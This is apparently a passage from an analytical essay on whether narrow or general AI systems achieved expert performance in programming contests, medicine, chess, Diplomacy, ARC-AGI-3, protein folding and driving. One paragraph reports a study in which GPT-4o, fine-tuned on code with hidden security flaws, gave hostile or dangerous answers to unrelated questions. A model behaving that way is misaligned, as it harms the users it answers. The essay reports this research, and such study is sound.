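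The developers concluded that general reinforcement learning had made the hand-made strategy unnecessary. But o3, the general model, had also received more training than the specialized o1-ioi, so the comparison does not show which approach works better with equal training. o3 could handle many kinds of task and needed little contest-specific work, but it may have been trained on many programming problems. OpenAI did not say how much of its training consisted of them.

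Results in 2025 supported OpenAI's conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that a group of OpenAI's general models, none of them trained for the contest, ranked sixth against 330 human contestants at that year's IOI. A month later, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), the company's general models solved all 12 problems at the university-level ICPC World Finals, where the best human team solved 11.

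Specialization still helped, however. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with a general model, gpt-oss-120b, by using an elaborate procedure to choose among its answers. In 2026 their group at NVIDIA also fine-tuned its own models. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured how each step affected a small general model's score on the same problems, where gold required 438.3 points.

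| Step | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of submitting programs and revising them from their scores | 468 |

Fine-tuning raised the weaker, small model's single-attempt score by 25 percentage points, but raised that of a stronger and much larger NVIDIA model by only 5. GLM-5.2, a Chinese general model without this contest training, still beat both, scoring 66 percent on one attempt.

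For the 2026 IOI, the team fine-tuned the larger model on solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general model. The resulting specialized model scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run followed the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was unofficial and used up to 760 GPUs. Ficek and colleagues tested their models only on programming, so the paper doesn't show whether the finished system is still general.

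### Medical models

Researchers had earlier compared general and specialized models in medicine, mostly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exams. Late in 2022, Google's general model Flan-PaLM answered 67.6 percent of them correctly. Google then adapted it into Med-PaLM by training a short string of extra input numbers on a small set of clinicians' examples, leaving the model itself unchanged. Med-PaLM scored about the same on the exam questions, but clinicians judged 92.6 percent of its written answers to be in line with the scientific consensus, compared with 61.9 percent of Flan-PaLM's and 92.9 percent of clinicians' own answers.

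| System | Year | Specialization | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 2022 | None for medicine | 67.6% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | Medical fine-tuning | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 2023 | Prompting only | 90.2% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | None | about 96% |
| MedGemma 27B | 2025 | Medical fine-tuning | 87.7% |

Medprompt was Microsoft's attempt to show that a general model could beat Med-PaLM 2 without medical fine-tuning. For each exam question, it found similar practice questions and put them in the prompt, with explanations that GPT-4 had written itself. It then asked the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 scored about 82 percent. Medprompt did involve some work for the task, since it drew its examples from thousands of labelled medical questions. But the method was not specific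 to medicine, and it also raised GPT-4's scores on exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering. A year later, o1-preview beat GPT-4's Medprompt score without using Medprompt.

MedGemma, which Google released in 2025, shows why people still specialize general models. The general model it started from, Gemma 3, scored about 75 percent, and medical training added about 13 points. Google says MedGemma came within three points of the general model DeepSeek-R1 at about a tenth of the running cost. In early 2026, the Chinese company Baichuan claimed that its medical model Baichuan-M3 beat OpenAI's general GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Baichuan ran that comparison itself, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

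In medicine and programming, specializing a general model reliably improves it, especially if the model is small. Newer general models have then tended to outperform the specialized ones, although the specialized models may still be cheaper to run.

### Does narrow training damage other abilities?

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage unrelated abilities. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Yihan Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a multilingual version of T5 on a single task made it worse at others. Much of the loss came from the model learning to give every answer in the format of its training task. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on code and mathematics, then tested its common sense, partly with WinoGrande. The model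 lost more common sense when they adjusted all its parameters than when they trained a small add-on and left the original parameters unchanged, but adjusting all the parameters usually taught it the new subject better.

This damage can sometimes be avoided. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess and reported that it also improved at coding, mathematics and logical reasoning and stayed about the same elsewhere. The training included reasoning through positions, which may explain the improvement. Google said it had trained MedGemma carefully enough to preserve Gemma's ability to follow instructions and work in languages other than English. Both are developers' reports on their own models, and a developer who found serious damage would have less reason to publish it.

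Narrow training can also change how a model behaves without making it less capable. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A system that does only one job for its users may therefore still have the range and faults of a general model.

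### Counting the victories

The next table applies the four criteria to the first system that reached or approached top human level at each of seven tasks. It leaves out open question answering because no single system can be identified as the first to do so.

| Task and system | Range | Training | Added work | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Deep Blue | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
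| Go: AlphaGo | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| *Jeopardy!*: Watson | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Winograd schemas: fine-tuned RoBERTa | Narrow | General | Narrow | Unclear |
| English–Czech news: Popel's Transformer | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Unclear |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold: Google's and OpenAI's models | General | General | General | General |
| Informatics Olympiad gold: o3 | General | General | General | General |
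| Narrow victories | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Some of these entries are debatable. AlphaGo counts as narrow on adaptability because adapting it to another game would have required a new archive of expert games and new hand-made features. AlphaZero later removed both requirements. Developers could quickly fine-tune another copy of RoBERTa, or train another translation network, but each would need a great many new examples.

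The choice of criterion changes the verdict only for Winograd schemas and translation, not for the three famous contests or the two recent olympiads. The count depends more on what one accepts as human level. If a silver medal is enough in mathematics, that victory goes to narrow systems, because AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry reached that level a year before the general models. If GPT-3 had come out a year earlier, Winograd schemas would count as a victory for general models on every criterion, since GPT-3 scored nearly as well as RoBERTa.

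### Which criterion to use

To decide what made a success possible, researchers should look at how the system was trained, preferably with an ablation. The practice problems used to fine-tune RoBERTa helped systems without a pretrained language model very little, so a researcher who classed RoBERTa as a narrow system and tried to match its score without broad pretraining would probably fail. The same is probably true of NVIDIA's contest model.

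Range is the better criterion for judging a system that people are about to use, because what it can do for its users, or for someone misusing it, depends on its present abilities. The Commission's approach is right on this point. But nobody can tell a system's range from a label like "medical model" or "coding model", or from knowing that it was fine-tuned, so somebody has to test the finished system on other tasks. If the developer publishes the model's weights, as Google did with MedGemma, other people can train it further, so its range at release is only a lower limit.

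This is also the most natural use of the word "narrow". Fine-tuned RoBERTa was a narrow system, even though its success came mainly from broad pretraining.

The work added for a task matters most to a developer deciding whether to specialize a model. OpenAI's hand-made strategy for o1-ioi added 407 rating points in 2024 but was obsolete within months, while MedGemma's training still saves its users money. Adaptability is more useful for forecasting. In 2017, the speed with which DeepMind could train a new AlphaZero network was a better guide to which board games machines would master next than the fact that each network played only one game.

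## How should a system that joins a general model to specialist tools be scored?

Researchers should split the task into subtasks and find out which part of the system did each one, instead of labeling the whole system narrow or general. A *hybrid system* joins a general model to specialist components, such as a chess engine or a program that plans moves. When it succeeds, people can credit either the components or the model, depending on which view they favor. Fine-tuned models raise a similar problem, but a hybrid's parts are usually easier to separate and test one at a time, because a fine-tuned model's broad and specialized training change the same parameters.

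### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

Queen, which Bhaskar and colleagues released in October 2026, chooses a chess move and explains it in English. Its two main parts are the Leela network, which plays chess much better than unaided general models, and SmolLM3, a small general language model with 3 billion parameters and almost no chess training.

Leela's network turns a position into 64 lists of numbers, one for each square. A set of connecting layers, the *bridge*, feeds these lists into SmolLM3 at 16 points. Each word SmolLM3 writes can therefore depend on what the chess network computed about the position. Queen does not use tree search when it plays.

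The team first kept both networks fixed and trained only the bridge and some new vocabulary for pieces and squares. The training questions had answers a program could work out. Early ones were as simple as which piece stands on a given square, and later ones covered which pieces would attack a square after up to eight more moves. The team then fine-tuned the model on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol to teach it the format. This early version was rated 1782.

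Seven more rounds of training, modelled on AlphaZero's, raised the rating to 2697. In each round, the model proposed three moves and analysed the position after each one. Another language model, Qwen3.8, merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. The team used Stockfish to discard explanations whose line of play was worse than the model's first attempt, and trained the next version on the rest.

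### Which part plays the chess?

On the Elo scale, a player with rating A should average this many points per game against a player with rating B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Leela's network is rated 2987, which is 290 Elo points above Queen, the system that contains it. The Elo formula gives the network an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−290/400)), or 0.84 per game, so it should score about 84 points in 100 games against Queen.

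| Stronger player | Weaker player | Gap | Expected score of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network (2987) | Queen (2697) | 290 | 84% |
| Queen (2697) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201) | 496 | 95% |
| Queen (2697) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2071) | 626 | 97% |
| Queen's early version (1782) | The same without Leela's network (514) | 1,268 | 99.9% |

The engine network supplies the playing strength, and passing its knowledge through a language model loses some of it. Queen beats the general models because it contains a chess specialist.

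The team removed the engine from the early version of Queen, to avoid repeating the expensive later training, so the resulting rating of 514 should be compared with the early version's 1782. Novaknown instead subtracted it from 2697 and reported that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points. Even the gap from 1782 is not a real measurement, because the model without the engine lost all 32 of its games, and the test gave a rating of 514 to any model that did so. The weakest opponent was rated 1978. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would expect to score about a tenth of a point across all the games, so a casual player would probably have received 514 too.

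The team's puzzle test is more informative. On 1,000 tactical positions, the early version avoided a mistake on its first move 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for the version without the engine. C1-4B, a language model of similar size that another group had trained on chess, scored 43.2 percent without an engine. It also lost all 32 games and received 514. Its puzzle result still shows that a small language model can learn more chess than the version of Queen without its engine did, though far less than Queen.

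In another test, the team kept the engine and skipped the question-and-answer training. This model also lost every game, and it avoided mistakes on only 1.3 percent of the puzzles. The early version did about equally badly without the engine as without the training, so these tests show that it needed both, but not what share of Queen's strength came from the engine. Leela's network would score 84 percent against Queen, which is better evidence that the strength comes from the engine.

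Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen was just copying Leela's preferred move and adding an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen and Leela chose different moves 53.8 percent of the time, which suggests that Queen was not simply copying. But the choice hardly mattered in these positions, so the test doesn't show that Queen has chess judgement of its own.

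### Which part explains it?

Leela's network outputs a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, draw or loss, so it can't explain anything. Queen got its ability to write English from SmolLM3's broad pretraining and learned the form of a chess explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol.

In Queen's explanations of the tactical puzzles, the first move avoided a mistake 91.6 percent of the time, about nine points more than in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When the whole predicted line of play had to be free of mistakes, Queen's lead fell to two points (68.8 percent to 66.9), possibly because Leela's network reads only the current position and the language model has to keep track of later ones itself.

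GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For accurate use of chess ideas such as forks and pins, Queen scored 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues think invented ideas can survive from one round of training to the next. Novaknown objected that the judge was also a competitor and that no human player rated the explanations. The judge's bias may have widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead, but it less easily explains Gemini's lead over Queen.

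### How reliable are the ratings?

Each model's 32 games included four against each test engine, and the team published no margins of error. With so few games, chance could easily move a rating by 80 points either way. That could explain why Queen's rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in one training round before rising again. Queen may also be somewhat stronger or weaker than the median grandmaster on Lichess, at 2730. The 290-point gap to Leela's network is probably real, although Novaknown noted that the paper does not explain how the team measured the network's rating.

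The ratings use the scale for fast games on Lichess, where ratings run higher than in official tournaments. The team set the scale using Leela networks of known strength, and four of the eight opponents also came from the Leela family. If these networks share a weakness that Queen exploits, its rating is too high, but the gaps between Queen and the general models are large enough that they would remain after correcting for this.

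### Cicero, a planner that negotiates

Queen divides clearly into a part that plays and a part that explains. The parts of Cicero, which Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, are harder to separate. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. A player who works alone rarely gets far, so people long thought Diplomacy needed social skill as well as tactics.

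Self-play isn't enough for Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a program practising only with copies of itself can settle on habits that make no sense to human allies. Cicero therefore learned from people as well. Its 2.7-billion-parameter language model was pretrained broadly on internet text, and Meta then fine-tuned it on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 online games.

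A separate planner chose the moves. It predicted the behaviour of each player *i* by looking for a strategy π that made this quantity as large as possible:

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here *u* is how well the strategy should work out for that player, given what the others are likely to do. The strategy τ imitates how people usually move after the same messages on the same board, and *D* measures how far π departs from it. The larger λ is, the more weight the planner gives to how people usually behave, rather than to each player's own advantage, when predicting moves. Weighing both let Cicero respond to a promise without assuming it would be kept, since an ally who would gain a lot by breaking it might do so.

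The planner then gave the language model an *intent*, a list of moves it had planned for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. If the intent was to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the language model might write a request for support there. Other programs discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. No message during the games indicated that anyone thought they were playing a computer.

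### What happens without Cicero's planner or its messages?

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the language model with and without information from the rest of the system. Expert players judged its messages in 126 situations.

| Version of the language model | Message fits the board | Message fits the plan | Notably good message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the state of the board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
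| With the board and the planner's intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The planner improved the messages, but this test doesn't show whether the messages helped Cicero win, because Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how a silent version would have done in the league.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing that. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent ordinary messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message was worth only 0.2 more supply centers than random ones, and the difference could easily have been chance. Playing as France, the easiest country, was worth 2.8 more supply centers than playing as Russia.

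Cicero won 20 of 24 games against people. Players recorded their planned moves before negotiating, so the researchers could see whether a message had changed anyone's mind. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 percent. Players who knew a computer was taking part could usually identify it by the end.

So Cicero won mainly because of its planner. But games between copies of Cicero probably understate the value of messages, because a copy doesn't hold silence against a potential ally. A human player might refuse to cooperate with someone who never writes or who sends nonsense. Testing Cicero against people with its messages removed would settle how much the messages matter, but nobody has published such a test.

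Diplomacy has a version without negotiation, which players call "gunboat" or "no-press". Meta's Diplodocus, the subject of *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), plays it with a similar kind of planner and no language model. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, credited Diplodocus with raising the skill ceiling of no-press play. A planner can therefore handle the tactical part of Diplomacy without a language model.

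*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play a full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation, without Cicero's specialist parts. Finishing a game is a much lower standard than beating experienced people, which Cicero did in 2022.

### When the added part is only memory

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise the question of which parts of a system count as the model and which as its tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

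To play, a language model needs a *harness*, the software that shows it each screen, passes on its actions and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarizes long histories.

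| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

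ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare companies because every model works under the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own visible notes. The Decoder reported an earlier reason for keeping special harnesses off the official ranking: their scores can reflect the intelligence of the people who built them. With a handmade harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one familiar game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

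OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that a generic harness can be unfair too. It said the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses both features in its ordinary products, so the higher figure is closer to what its customers get.

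The two positions are compatible. Someone comparing Astra with another model should use 62.7 percent. News reports, including TNW's, instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Someone asking whether a general model can do the task should accept 99.9 percent, because the Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. Remembering one's own reasoning is not a specialist skill as evaluating a chess position is.

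ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. These programs were narrow, but a general model chose to write them during the test. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no way to run code.

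### A scoring procedure

These cases suggest four steps for scoring a hybrid system.

First, scorers should divide the task into subtasks before looking at the results, so that nobody can choose a division that favours their side. For Queen, the subtasks are choosing a move and explaining it. For Cicero, they are choosing moves and negotiating.

Next, researchers should run each part alone on every subtask it can attempt. This step identified Leela's network as the source of Queen's strength. If a part can't attempt a subtask, they should record that instead of giving it a zero. A zero would treat Leela's network, which can't give explanations, like a commentator who gives confused ones.

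Evaluators should then remove each part in turn and measure the remaining system under realistic conditions. Some of the opponents or questions should be easy enough for a weakened system to score something, because if it loses every game, evaluators can learn very little about how much weaker it has become.

Finally, scorers should record who chose and built each tool. If engineers built a tool for the task, success on the subtask it performs should be credited to narrow engineering, as with the handmade submission strategy that OpenAI added to o1-ioi. A general-purpose feature, such as memory, counts as part of the general model. If the model writes its own tool during the test, the model gets the credit. If the model calls Stockfish, Stockfish gets credit for the chess and the model gets credit only for knowing when to call it.

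| System | Subtask | Which part deserves most of the credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Choosing strong moves | Leela's network, a narrow system |
| Queen | Explaining them | SmolLM3, a general model fine-tuned for chess |
| Cicero | Choosing moves | The planner, a narrow system |
| Cicero | Negotiating in English | A general model fine-tuned for Diplomacy |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | Working out unfamiliar games | The general model |

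### Where the procedure fails

The procedure works worst when developers train the parts together. Queen's final language model spent seven rounds learning to use Leela's output, so removing the engine afterwards would mostly show that the model had come to depend on it. The fairer test is to train a replacement without the engine from the start. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for the early version but left out the later rounds because of the cost. Even a full retraining would only show how well one replacement did, as C1-4B's better puzzle score suggests.

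The contributions of a system's parts also need not add up to its total score. Adding Leela's network to SmolLM3 turned a system that lost every game into one that plays like a grandmaster, while adding SmolLM3 to Leela's network lowered its rating by 290 points. There is no single correct way to divide the combined system's rating of 2697 between them. When parts overlap, removing them one at a time can understate what they contribute together. Removing any one of Watson's scoring programs hardly changed its accuracy, but removing all of them lowered it by 21 points.

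A general model can also help build a system without being part of it. AlphaProof practised on problems that Gemini had translated, and Queen learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations. Testing each part of the finished system would miss this help, so researchers have to remove it from the training instead. The Princeton team tried this by replacing GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with ones that a program had assembled from templates and Stockfish's analysis. The model trained on these started at 2115 instead of 1782, and it was still ahead after three rounds, at 2497 to 2346. Queen therefore did not need GPT-5.6 Sol to play well. But both versions relied on Qwen3.8 to merge their analyses, and the team did not test a version without it.

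## Does cheap checking or simulation explain which tasks fell to narrow systems?

Easy checking or simulation only partly explains which tasks fell to narrow systems. The hypothesis is that narrow systems win where a computer can easily simulate the task or check answers, while general models win where success takes broad knowledge and human judgement. This fits chess and Go. But specialized systems also came first in translation, on *Jeopardy!* and in predicting protein shapes, where nobody could easily simulate the task and automatic checking was limited. Their developers had plenty of data on the task instead. Developers now also train general models on problems that a program can check, so easy checking no longer favours narrow systems.

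### Where the idea comes from

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that a problem suited to AI should have an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go meets all three conditions. It has about 10^170 possible positions, every game has a winner, and a computer can play out any sequence of moves exactly.

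In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei, an AI researcher who worked on OpenAI's o1, proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a Sudoku puzzle that may take an hour to solve and seconds to check. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei counted a task as easy to check if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem with all these properties.

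Both of them were asking which tasks AI can do at all, not comparing narrow systems with general ones. The claim about narrow systems is a further inference that a system able to learn everything from practice doesn't need broad reading.

Hassabis and Wei also reasoned mostly from successes. Hassabis's conditions describe the systems DeepMind had already built. Wei supported his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them, but noted that hard-to-check benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular. As a result, few well-known benchmarks contain hard-to-check tasks that could have shown the law to be wrong.

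### What a simulator, a checker and a dataset each provide

A simulator shows a system the results of its actions, so the system can practise without limit. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself this way. But a simulator may not show whether those results are good. A driving simulator can show that braking hard makes the car behind swerve, but someone still has to decide whether braking was right. The rules of chess specify both the effect of each move and what counts as checkmate.

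A checker marks answers but does not supply problems to practise on. AlphaProof had a perfect checker in Lean, but DeepMind still had to produce enough problems for it to work on.

It also matters whether the checker is available when the system is in use. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition mathematics problem that a program can mark only against a known answer. Developers can train a model on either kind. On a new coding task, the model can run the tests and try again, but a new mathematics problem has no answer key. NVIDIA's small contest model, for example, gained far more from submitting programs and revising them than from reinforcement learning.

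Google's AlphaEvolve relies entirely on checking during use. It proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Researchers usually worry that a system will do well only on the problems it practiced, but that does not matter here because they want only the answer to this one problem.

A dataset contains correct answers to a limited number of cases, and a system trained on it learns to produce similar ones. A dataset can cover tasks that no program can simulate or score, such as translating a speech, but it doesn't let the system find out what happens when it tries something new. AlphaGo learned first from a dataset of human games and then from simulated games against itself.

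### The tasks compared

In the table, "narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks that the finished system can do.

| Task | Simulator | Checker | Task-specific data | Breadth of knowledge needed | First at expert level | Leader now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact | Result of the game | 700,000 games between strong players | Little | Deep Blue (narrow) | Narrow engines |
| Go | Exact | Result of the game | 30 million positions from human games | Little | AlphaGo (narrow) | Narrow programs |
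| *Jeopardy!* | None | Answers to old clues | Thousands of old clues | Great | Watson (narrow) | Probably general models |
| Winograd schemas | None | Answer key | About 1,300 similar problems, later over 40,000 | Great | Fine-tuned RoBERTa (narrow) | General models |
| Translation | None | Rough automatic scores | Millions of sentence pairs in major languages | Great | Popel's English–Czech system (narrow) | General models, for most language pairs |
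| Olympiad mathematics | Lean, for formal proofs | Lean, for formal proofs | 300,000 steps from human proofs | Moderate | Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal models (general) | Both kinds reached gold in 2025 |
| Contest programming | Running the program | Test cases | Past contest problems | Moderate | o3 (general) | Both kinds reach gold |
| Protein structure | None that is cheap | Laboratory work, often for years | About 170,000 known structures | Little outside biology | AlphaFold 2 (narrow) | Narrow systems |
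| City driving | Approximate | Partial | Over 200 million driverless miles | Little, except in rare situations | Waymo, in its service areas (narrow) | Waymo (narrow) |

The hypothesis is a poor predictor of which kind of system reached expert level first. Four of these tasks have an exact or nearly exact checker that works on new problems: chess, Go, mathematics in Lean and programming. Narrow systems reached expert level first in two of them and general models in the other two. In the remaining five tasks, the hypothesis predicts general models, but the first system could do only that task. The hypothesis is therefore right for two of the nine tasks. Treating a silver medal in mathematics as expert level and classing RoBERTa as general because of its pretraining raises that to only four.

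*Jeopardy!* would fit the hypothesis if an answer key counted as a checker. But then almost any exam would count as easy to check, and the hypothesis would wrongly predict that narrow systems lead at answering factual questions.

A better rule is that narrow systems tend to come first where their developers can get plenty of feedback on the task, including ordinary data. Hassabis's conditions allow for this, since he accepted data as a substitute for a simulator. Narrow systems then seem to keep their lead on tasks that need little outside knowledge and lose it on tasks that need a lot. In the table, general models lead or probably lead on the three tasks that need great breadth, and narrow systems lead on the four that need little. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because breadth was judged after the results were known, and many people would have rated chess higher before 1997.

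### Quiz questions and translation

Watson could not check its answers during a game, but its engineers could test every change on thousands of old clues with known answers. Watson learned from this feedback how to weigh evidence for one kind of question, so what it learned was far less useful when IBM turned to medicine.

Translation is harder for the hypothesis to explain because it lacks two of Wei's properties. A sentence has many good translations, so people do not agree on a single right answer, and automatic scores correlate only loosely with quality. Neural translation still succeeded because Google and others had millions of sentences that people had already translated.

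The amount of training data also explains differences in translation quality between languages better than ease of checking does. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* reports a talk in which Wei described AI as superhuman at competition mathematics but weak at translating rare languages such as Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and Canada. The article's explanation is that mathematics is easier to verify. That may be why AI is better at mathematics than at translation in general, but it can't be why AI translates French better than Tlingit. A bilingual speaker can judge a Tlingit translation in much the same way as a French one. Fewer people can judge the Tlingit, but the bigger difference is how little Tlingit text there is to learn from.

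### AlphaFold

Nobody seems to have called protein structure prediction AI-complete, but it is a good test of the explanation because it has a clear goal and no simulator that can quickly check a guess. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists want to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Hassabis cited an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes. Determining one structure in a laboratory can take years, so DeepMind could not have AlphaFold make millions of guesses and test each one.

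Protein structure prediction had a public database instead. Over several decades, laboratories had worked out about 170,000 structures and deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, which DeepMind used as the starting point for training. The field also had a trusted contest, CASP, which has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Predictions had to be accurate to about the width of an atom to be useful to laboratory scientists. According to Hassabis, the field had made little progress for a decade before the first AlphaFold in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached the required accuracy in 2020.

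AlphaFold 2 learned from the 170,000 structures, but its designers also built evolutionary and physical constraints into the network, so Hassabis described it as a hybrid. Evolution helps because related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other, so comparing many versions gives clues about which parts are close together. Even with this built-in knowledge of biology, AlphaFold is still narrow by range.

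Because users cannot easily check a predicted structure, they need to know when to trust it. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, which summarizes an interview with a DeepMind research leader, attributes part of AlphaFold's success to accurate estimates of its own uncertainty. Watson's engineers had worked on confidence estimates for a similar reason.

### Robotaxis

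Driving was one of the last tasks to join the informal list of AI-complete problems. In kraemahz's LessWrong discussion *Is full self driving an AGI complete problem*, one reply argued that a car only has to make decisions that people make in a few seconds, so it doesn't need much of what general intelligence includes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), also thought that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level intelligence. But he thought any machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive, so good self-driving should come first. He quoted Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years".

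Brooks counted a service as an autonomous taxi only if it had no safety driver, ran on ordinary streets and took paying members of the public where they chose to go. No service met the first condition when he wrote. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now meets all three inside its service areas. *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (Infobae, 2026) reported in October that Waymo operated in 15 US cities and had given 15 million rides in 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulators' data to put its California rides at about 357,000 a week in September 2026.

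Waymo's service is still small. It announced 500,000 paid rides a week across the country in March 2026, while Uber provides more than a million passenger trips an *hour*, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo, along with other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Brooks also wanted a taxi to go anywhere an ordinary taxi goes, but Waymo's cars stay inside mapped areas, which the company is gradually extending. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such extension.

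People also still help the cars. In the third quarter, remote staff assisted stopped cars in California about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the staff could not keep up, and robotaxis stalled in traffic (SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026)).

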